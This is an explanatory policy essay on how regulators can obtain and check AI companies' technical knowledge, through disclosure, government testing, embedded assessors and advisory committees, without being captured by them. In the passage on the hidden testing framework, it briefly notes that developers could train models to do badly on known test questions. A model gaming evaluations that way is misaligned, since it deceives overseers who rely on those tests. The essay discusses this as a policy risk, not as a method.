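# How governments can use AI companies' technical knowledge in safety rules without letting the companies write them

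## What governments need from AI companies, and how advice turns into capture

Governments that write safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence depend on technical knowledge that few people outside the industry have. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), know how their models work and where they fail, but they also stand to gain or lose from the rules. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, banks and chemicals face the same problem, and governments have developed many procedures to deal with it, including compulsory disclosure, advisory committees, jointly drafted codes, technical standards and public comment. All of these give officials better information, but they also give companies influence over the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when companies use that influence to turn a rule away from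 the public interest and toward their own.

### A question an official cannot answer alone

Suppose a legislature orders an agency to put extra duties on any AI model that could do serious damage in a cyberattack. The official drafting the rule has to specify which test result makes a model subject to those duties.

One available definition comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when a user gives it only a broad goal. In 2026, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model having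 reached this level.

Outside testers' measurements do not settle the matter either. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks and records how far a model gets in attacking them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, includes tests on real software and hardware, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. In a separate set of 22 smaller, well-defined tasks, it solved 20 at least once.

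That model counts as able to do serious damage if the rule is based on the smaller tasks, but not if the rule requires solving an Elite challenge. The difficulty labels also need checking, because the model did better on Hard than on Medium.

There are other facts the official cannot look up at all. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, because it tests them before anyone outside sees them, and it knows about incidents inside the company. OpenAI said in its statement on Astra that the model had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and whoever was running a model holds the records of what it did in an episode like that. Developers also keep training methods private. An expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier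 models, at a time when some disclosure was still the industry norm.

Governments also need to know how much a safeguard slows the model, how many legitimate users it turns away, and how many engineers it occupies. Whether a rule looks reasonable often depends on these estimates, and they are the ones companies have the most reason to distort. A developer that dislikes the rule will want them high, while one that has already paid for the safeguard may want them low so that every other developer has to adopt it.

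### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in 1971. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this line to AI. Stigler's classic examples were state weight limits on lorries and occupational licensing. He proposed detecting capture by seeing who gains from a regulation and inferring its purpose from that gain.

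Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find some. In their definition capture happens when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to suit the industry, and when the industry's own "intent and action" bring this about. Whoever alleges capture should therefore show three things:

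1. An account of the public interest, specific enough that somebody else could prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first is harder than it sounds. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether to pass a statute at all, so there is often no such statute to read. When Wei and colleagues asked the experts they interviewed what the regulation of general-purpose AI should aim at, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

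Most accusations fail on the third. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to. A leaked email in which an AI executive looked forward to a friendly agency would be equally weak evidence.

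Lobbying alone does not meet the definition of capture, and neither does a company wanting the same rule as the public. A developer that lobbies for a loophole and fails to get it has not captured the regulator. Nor has one that asks for compulsory security testing and gets it, if the testing protects people. The cases in between are harder to judge. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it, and concluded that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law would explain the same silence.

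They admit that such a high standard of proof will miss some real capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled which airlines could fly where, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. The standard is reasonable for an accusation but a poor one for deciding when to take precautions, because by the time anyone could meet it the rule would be decades old.

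### The case for keeping companies close

Reiss (2012), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, complains that "capture" has become a "boo-word" that ends discussion. She argues that companies can warn regulators about unintended harmful side effects of regulation, and that it is an empirical question when a close relationship between the two serves the public.

Her argument is probably stronger for AI than for older industries. AI regulators have not had the decades that agencies overseeing medicines or aircraft have had to train their own experts. In a policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that they struggle to hire specialists whom private employers pay better. He adds that only people working close to the frontier may be able to foresee some of the new risks. An agency that excludes the companies may well write a rule that relies on the wrong test, which a developer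 can pass without being any safer, or one that forbids something harmless and overlooks something dangerous.

Companies also have their own reasons to want rules that work. One expert told Wei and colleagues that badly designed regulation is bad for business, and another thought some companies could fully support making public health and safety a priority. Wei and colleagues, who were studying capture, regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable.

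Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the net benefit of a regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to scrap the rule or start again. Contributors to their book examined a range of mostly American agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, and found capture far from complete in each. If AI regulation turns out similar, a rule that developers have softened may still be worth having, and an official who refuses to hear them for fear of capture could do more harm than capture would. But those agencies had established staffs and long records of checking what industry told them, and a new AI regulator would start without either.

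This case leaves open how governments should sort the advice they receive. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They had real expertise, and they mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

### How a US rule is made, and how information can capture it

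Most binding federal safety rules in the United States go through notice and comment. Congress first passes a statute that gives an agency the authority to make rules. The agency's staff study the problem and draft a proposal, often after talking to the firms and groups it will affect. The agency then publishes the proposal, and anybody may send in written comments. The agency must consider the comments, answer the important ones and issue a final rule with its reasons. The proposal, comments, studies and meeting records go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking. Those affected by the rule can ask the agency to reconsider or go to court, where judges check the agency's reasoning against that file. The White House accord of September 2026 on AI came about outside this procedure.

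Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that the openness of rulemaking has a side effect its reformers did not foresee. In the 1970s they wanted to stop decisions being made behind closed doors, and they won open records and wide rights to take part. But the law does not limit how much a participant may submit, and the agency may not set any of it aside unread. The prospect of a lawsuit pushes everyone to submit more. A well-funded company can keep up a stream of letters, calls, memoranda, comments and petitions throughout the life of the rule. Groups with small budgets cannot read it all and drop out one by one, until the agency hears mostly from one side.

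This is information capture, which Wagner defines as "the excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over a rulemaking. A participant can win by wearing opponents down without persuading them. It works even on honest officials who are determined to resist pressure. Wagner also argues that it can happen without any intent to manipulate, because the incentives still encourage participants to submit more and more material.

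That last claim is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. A rule that favored industry because everyone else had run out of time to read would fail their third test, though it would be just as bad for the public. Wagner's view is more useful for designing a procedure, because a safeguard aimed only at bad motives would not stop such a rule.

Wagner based her argument about information capture on the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution and toxics rules. AI shares the conditions she names: technical questions dominate, and the people a rule would protect are scattered and poorly funded. But the evidence from AI points to a different use of information. Companies withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while flooding officials with information came up in just one. Those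 interviews date from early 2024, when no federal rule on general-purpose AI existed, so companies had no such rule to target with flooding. Choosing which facts an official sees can steer a decision as surely as flooding the official with information, and information capture in AI covers both.

### Rules too weak to bind, or too heavy for rivals

Capture could make AI rules stricter or weaker. The kind Stigler described produces heavy regulation that incumbents can bear but newcomers cannot. A licence for training large models might do this, as might a testing requirement that costs a start-up as much as a large company. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced, or keeps them from being written. They observe that most public alarm in recent decades has been about this kind.

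Investors, publishers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and opponents of a central regulator worry mainly about the heavy kind of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses capture as one argument against creating a government AI regulator at all. It argues that capture need not involve corruption and that AI developers would not be the only ones attempting it, since AI also threatens the interests of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies. The argument deserves an answer, but some of those who make it have a stake in the conclusion. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that stand to benefit. One of their examples is a submission by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also announced that it would fund political candidates opposed to what it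 called misguided regulation.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that rules would be too weak to matter or that there would be none. One pointed to efforts in Europe to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they still had to make their products profitable. Another said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

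Both reasons have weakened. Frontier developers now have large businesses to protect, and cheaper rivals have narrowed the gap. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. The fear of heavy rules is therefore better founded than it was when those experts spoke.

A single rule can also pose both dangers. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, which would cost it nothing and would force competitors to match them. Such a rule would be too weak to change what the leading developer does but would still hurt its competitors.

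### What researchers have found in AI so far

Wei and colleagues found that earlier research on capture in general-purpose AI policy was limited, and for their 2024 study they asked policy experts how the industry was influencing American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

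| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings for officials |
| Influence over academia | 10 | Funding university research that needs company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping the contents of training data secret |
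| Social and intellectual status | 7 | Officials who want to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Information overload | 1 | Heavy industry comment on a federal AI risk framework |

These counts reflect the opinions of a small sample that the researchers chose for expertise and convenience, and the table they showed people must have shaped the answers. Still, the top of the list shows that the experts worried less about money changing hands than about who decides what gets discussed. One said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have all the statistics, and that an official who accepts those terms has already lost. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it has been while the debate is still going on.

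Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a far more alarmed conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around the final EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and the flouting or strained reading of existing law on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. They write that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency.

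The number 249 is too unreliable to support that. Two people read every article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles out of 100 and none in common in 35. The number also depends heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories that researchers had shared and in 3% of the Reuters stories. That gap reflects how the articles were reported and selected, not how much lobbying took place. Reporters seldom see private meetings, and people interested in lobbying are more likely to share articles about it.

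News coverage is good evidence of companies' public arguments and of documented job moves and lawsuits, but poor evidence of what happened in a closed meeting. It also cannot show that a clause in a rule would have read differently without the company. Birhane and colleagues say they make no finding about causes or about how much capture has occurred. Several of their mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or breaking copyright law, need not involve a regulator. The study offers a good deal of the evidence Carpenter and Moss require on industry action, but almost none on policy shifts.

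### CAISSI, the government's own tester

An American official who wants to check what a developer says can turn to CAISSI, a small centre in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, with a brief to support what Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described as the administration's light-touch approach. It got its present name later. It also leads a testing taskforce that had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026,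 according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI does not write binding rules, and it tests American models under voluntary agreements with developers. Officially, it is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The office that would check developers' claims is therefore also responsible for helping those developers.

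Its independence is in doubt for another reason. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version that ABC News ran, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These accounts describe pressure from politicians, not developers, so they are not evidence of capture by industry. But if the centre does not publish, it is of little use to an outside group trying to answer a developer's comment in a docket.

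## Getting the facts by law, by testing and by hiring experts

Companies can tell an official what a model does and what a safeguard costs. They have no special standing to say how much danger the public should accept, but a loosely worded question can invite an answer to both. The official should therefore sort the questions before contacting any developer. Here are six that would come up in writing the cyberattack rule:

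| Question | Kind | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many of a set of hacking challenges does the model solve with its safeguards off? | Fact | Developers and government testers |
| How many legitimate security researchers does a safeguard turn away? | Fact | Developers, with an outside check on their records |
| How many engineers would the safeguard occupy? | Fact, but an estimate | Several developers, separately |
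| How many blocked researchers is one prevented attack worth? | Choice | The agency, within its statute |
| Should the duties start when a model solves small tasks, or only the hardest ones? | Choice | The agency, within its statute |
| How long should the government have a model before release? | Both | Testers on how long a test takes, the agency on how much delay to accept |

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to assess models with advanced hacking abilities. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model before the developer released it to selected partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. It would help to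 know how much of the cut from 90 days to 30 came from evidence about how long testing takes and how much from a preference for speed.

Separating facts from judgements gets harder when someone has to design a test. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and whether that counts as being able to do it depends on how cautious one wants to be. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" also contains a judgement about what is bad enough to matter. An official who copied it into a rule would let OpenAI make that choice, even if every fact the company supplied was accurate. It is safer for the agency to ask developers for the result of every attempt and the test conditions, and to set the pass mark itself.

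### Why companies keep quiet

Much of what the official wants to know would count against the companies that know it. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, analyse this as a game among the firms in an industry. A regulation usually binds all of them, so one firm's disclosure can raise costs for the rest, and they all gain if everybody keeps quiet. Their simplest version has two firms, with Firm A's payoff first in each cell:

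| | B keeps quiet | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A discloses** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps quiet, A does best by keeping quiet too (a payoff of 10 against 8). A should talk only if it expects B to talk (6 against 0). Since both firms get their highest payoff from silence, and each knows that the other knows this, neither talks.

Suppose B has built a safeguard that A would find expensive to copy. In this second version of the game, B gets 11 for disclosing alone, because the rule that follows hurts A more. B then discloses regardless of what A does. A can predict this, so it discloses too and gets 4 instead of nothing. Regulators can also produce this result by offering favourable treatment. If B stood to get only 9 from disclosing alone, treatment worth another 2 would be enough to make it disclose. A firm may also disclose just because it suspects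 that a rival is about to.

Something like this happened with aerosol sprays in the 1970s. Manufacturers opposed a ban on CFCs, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer, until S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove them from all its products. It could do this because it had worked out how to use water-based propellants two decades earlier, and few of its aerosols still contained CFCs. Its announcement showed officials that a ban was feasible. A frontier developer that already runs a costly safeguard is in a similar position, and its evidence that the safeguard works would be valuable. But it also gains if the rule describes its own safeguard, so officials should use its evidence and get the rule's wording from someone else.

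Firms that share information with regulators may face retaliation from others in their industry. A former vice president of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, other firms in the industry attacked it, and competitors occasionally tried to hold up its new construction. There are so few frontier developers that the others could probably guess which one had talked to regulators.

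The game assumes that a firm either discloses everything truthfully or discloses nothing, a simplification that Coglianese and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for AI because companies may release only flattering facts, a worry raised by experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. To guard against this, Coglianese and colleagues recommend that regulators check several sources against each other and deal with the same firms for years, so that a firm caught misleading them loses credibility. They add that when similar firms disagree about what a rule would cost, the lower figure deserves more trust, because firms have a reason to overstate costs. That advice is risky for AI, because a developer that has already paid for a safeguard may want to understate its cost.

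Coglianese and colleagues also rate six ways of getting information. They judge how well each one finds firms that already have a reason to share information, and how well it gives reluctant firms a reason to do so. The ratings are judgements based on theory and past cases, not measurements.

| Method | Finds willing firms | Persuades reluctant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that depends on disclosure | Medium | Low |
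| Compulsory disclosure | Low | High |
| Rewards and public recognition | Low | High |
| Voluntary requests | High | Low |
| Formal hearings, comments and committees | Medium | Low |
| Informal contact | High | High |

### Orders to disclose, and inspections

An American agency can order companies to hand over documents if Congress has given it that power, the request serves a legitimate purpose and the demand is not patently unreasonable. Courts have interpreted these conditions generously, and in 1950 the Supreme Court accepted "official curiosity" as reason enough, provided the subject fell within the agency's authority. Congress has not yet passed a law granting this power specifically over frontier AI developers, although bills are pending. California already requires some reports from them, and New York will from January 2027.

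Even with such a statute, the official would have to know what to ask for. Companies tend to answer the exact question and volunteer nothing else, and it is hard to tell whether an answer is complete. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency the scientific studies they have conducted on toxic substances, and a court could fine them up to $25,000 a day for failing to do so. When the agency offered a five-year amnesty, companies came forward with 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some said the original rules had been ambiguous, which may be true, but the agency had not known which studies it lacked.

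An AI agency could expect similar gaps. It would have only a few developers to supervise, so it could check each one more closely than the EPA could check the chemical industry. But a reporting duty covers only the tests a developer has run, and Coglianese and colleagues point out that firms sometimes prefer not to produce information that would help a regulator. A rule that requires reports on dangerous abilities should therefore also specify which tests developers must run.

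Agencies that license products can refuse approval until they see the data. The Food and Drug Administration does this with new drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration with aircraft. Coglianese and colleagues rate the method low for getting reluctant firms to disclose information, because applicants want to submit whatever wins approval. Eli Lilly, for example, left overseas deaths out of its application for the drug Oraflex. By the time the company pleaded guilty and withdrew the drug, it had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States.

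The same method can work well for a different regulator, because companies are less guarded when they want something. Tobacco companies described in their patent applications how well they could control nicotine levels, and the FDA later used those applications to argue that cigarettes were drug-delivery devices. A developer that advertises a model's hacking skill to security customers or investors produces similar evidence, which officials can read without asking permission.

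A company may agree to an inspection that an agency has no legal power to demand if the agency might soon get that power or might act anyway. The FDA had no authority to enter cigarette factories, and nobody on the team drafting its tobacco rule had ever been inside one. After Commissioner David Kessler took an interest in regulating tobacco, the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show the agency around a plant. Coglianese and colleagues think he most likely hoped to prevent or soften the rule. By contrast, when the EPA asked several dozen chemical plants to accept security visits after September 11, 2001, only a few cooperated.

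### What developers let CAISSI test

Governments can also run their own tests. Kessler first asked an FDA laboratory to prove that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its staff repeated their tests hundreds of times but got no useful results. AI models suit government testing better, because a tester with access can run the same model that the developer has and repeat an attack as often as the budget allows. But testing cannot show what went into the training data or what happened in an incident inside the company.

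CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with NIST in 2024 give the centre major new models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

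This is better access than most regulators have had to an unfinished product. But developers give it voluntarily, and no regulator can fine one that declines to sign, so CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers. An agency that wanted to base a rule on CAISI's results would also have to put them in the docket for opponents to examine, which it could not do with results that are classified or that a developer insists on keeping confidential.

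Executive Order 14409 added a second, more secretive procedure alongside these agreements. Under it, national security officials build a classified test of hacking ability and decide which models are "covered". The government then asks participating developers for early access to those models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order does not require licensing or clearance. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. This is evidence that industry acted and that the order was weakened, but it does not show that the calls caused the changes or that the broader version would have served the public better.

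The White House said in August that it had finished the detailed framework for the scheme, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There is a good argument for hiding the test questions, since developers could train models to do badly on them and attackers could learn from them, but it does not justify hiding which companies saw the framework before it was final.

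The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes giving an assessment role to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold Defense Department contracts, have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but it would let the government check a classified result without asking another AI company.

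### The European Union's power to demand and inspect

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, can get information without a developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce demands for documents and information, whether or not the developer has signed the Code of Practice. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger.

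The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for not answering, but it would first have to detect the problem, which the EPA failed to do with the 11,000 studies.

CAISSI may nevertheless learn some things sooner. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission's powers cover a developer's work on an unreleased model. Developers regularly give CAISSI such models, sometimes with the safeguards off. Coglianese and colleagues generally advise regulators to look for a cooperative source before issuing an order, because an order creates hostility that is hard to undo and because informal talks help regulators learn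 what to demand. European officials can take both steps, but CAISSI can't issue an order if a developer refuses to cooperate.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two frontier developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI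 can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

People inside a company can notice things that nobody outside would have thought to ask about, such as a skipped test or a disagreement among staff over a result. Compulsory reports are weakest at revealing these things. But METR's staff at Anthropic differ from bank examiners in whom they work for. A bank examiner belongs to an agency that can order the bank to change, and reports to that agency regardless of what the bank thinks. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, and an official writing a rule cannot tell them what to look into.

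Redaction rights are reasonable where a report would reveal trade secrets or a method of attack, but they also let the company decide what officials do not see. An agency that wanted to rely on these reports could ask for the full text in confidence, and for a published version that marks every cut and gives the reason. If a company refused, the agency would at least know how much weight to give its report.

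### Employees who talk, and the case for some secrecy

Some employees will tell the government what their company wants to keep secret. While the FDA was preparing its tobacco rule, its investigators sought out current and former industry employees, promised them confidentiality and appealed to their sense of civic duty. Most of those they approached talked, and one confirmed that the technology existed to make tobacco without nicotine. An insider's tip to New York's attorney general also started the inquiry into American mutual funds that led to new regulation in 2003.

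The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further and written whistleblower protection into its rules. Nuclear plants and their contractors may not fire employees, cut their pay or otherwise punish them for reporting violations. They also may not settle an employment dispute on terms that stop the employee from talking to the commission. Similar rules would suit AI, where mainly staff know about unreleased models and internal incidents. They would probably protect AI employees less well, because only a handful may know about a given test and the company could work out who had spoken.

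That risk is central to the conclusions of Coglianese and colleagues. Administrative law has for decades pushed agencies toward openness, and they argue that this makes it harder to learn what an industry would rather hide. A firm that breaks with its industry at a public hearing does so in front of everyone able to punish it. On the telephone it can talk safely, and the official can reward it with information or discreetly favourable treatment. They even suggest that letting an individual firm capture a regulator to a limited degree may serve the public, if the firm gives up information that improves the rule.

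The argument is right about where the information is, but the privacy that protects an informant would also hide a bad bargain. Coglianese and colleagues admit that regulators who work this way are making special deals while avoiding the accusation that they do. For most of the questions in the table at the start of this section, officials can avoid the trade-off through what Coglianese and colleagues call double sourcing, which means using a tip only after confirming it by other means. If an employee says privately that a safeguard fails under a certain attack, the agency can run that attack itself or order the developer to hand over its own results, and then put the results in the docket. The public then sees the evidence for the rule without learning who gave the tip.

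### Experts on the government's own staff

All of these methods need somebody in the agency who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kessler recalled that when tobacco companies answered the FDA's questions, "we had no way to challenge them." Governments mostly find such people in the industry. Kessler's team included an FDA employee who had once worked for the tobacco industry. Stephen Breyer, before he joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the federal road safety agency might never have finished its tyre-labelling rule without an official who had spent thirty-five years at a tyre company.

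Officials who move from an agency to industry may be tempted to please a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for this among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide which inventions get patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, and were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

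*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results were consistent with lawyers enforcing the law aggressively to show private law firms how good they are. But there were some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending firm employed many former SEC lawyers.

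The difference may arise because a trial lawyer wins a reputation by beating the other side in public, while an examiner who approves a weak patent is unlikely to attract notice. Both studies are observational, and neither covered people who join a regulator from industry. But they suggest that an AI agency should worry more about quiet decisions on single companies, such as whether a particular model falls under a rule, than about published evaluations, where a tester who catches a developer's mistake gains professionally. Barring officials from decisions about a recent or prospective employer would deal with much of the danger and still let the agency hire people who know the field.

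The United States has not tried very hard to hire experts. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, became its director and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

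### Whom CAISSI answers to

Rules about future employers would not reduce pressure from the White House, which is the threat that the autumn's news reports about CAISSI describe. The plan was to move three of the centre's senior officials and have them report to two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

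That explanation is plausible, and some people told the Associated Press that being nearer the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. The account of the informal reporting line comes from two former officials who would not be named, and neither they nor the critics cited a finding that anyone had changed. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might well prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with powers, but the request hardly suggests that OpenAI wants the centre silenced.

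The reported limits on publication do the most harm to someone writing a rule. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. The centre has still published some work, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out after that report. But that assessment does not help an official check what OpenAI or Google says about its own models. A statute could require CAISI to publish its results and give its director a fixed term. Until then, the official can compare what CAISI says privately with the tests of the same American models that Britain's AISI still publishes.

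## Setting up an advisory committee that includes AI companies

On an advisory committee, a university researcher can challenge a developer's engineer while both look at the same data. Private talks and government tests don't allow this, because they give officials facts from one company at a time. American agencies had 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 financial year, including 264 at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

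The Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most federal advisory committees. Congress passed it after finding that committees had multiplied without consistent rules. A Senate report that year warned that without public scrutiny they might exert "subjective influence not in the public interest". The Act applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice and at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. It would cover a committee on the cyberattack rule if even one member were an OpenAI engineer.

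### Creating the committee

If an official wants a committee that no statute requires, the agency must first consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal committees. It must explain why it needs the committee, why the committee is essential to its work and in the public interest, and why the agency itself, an existing committee or something simpler, such as a public hearing, couldn't do the job. A hearing would collect the companies' positions just as well, but a committee is worth the trouble if its members will work through evidence together, for instance by agreeing how to run a hacking test so that two developers' results are comparable.

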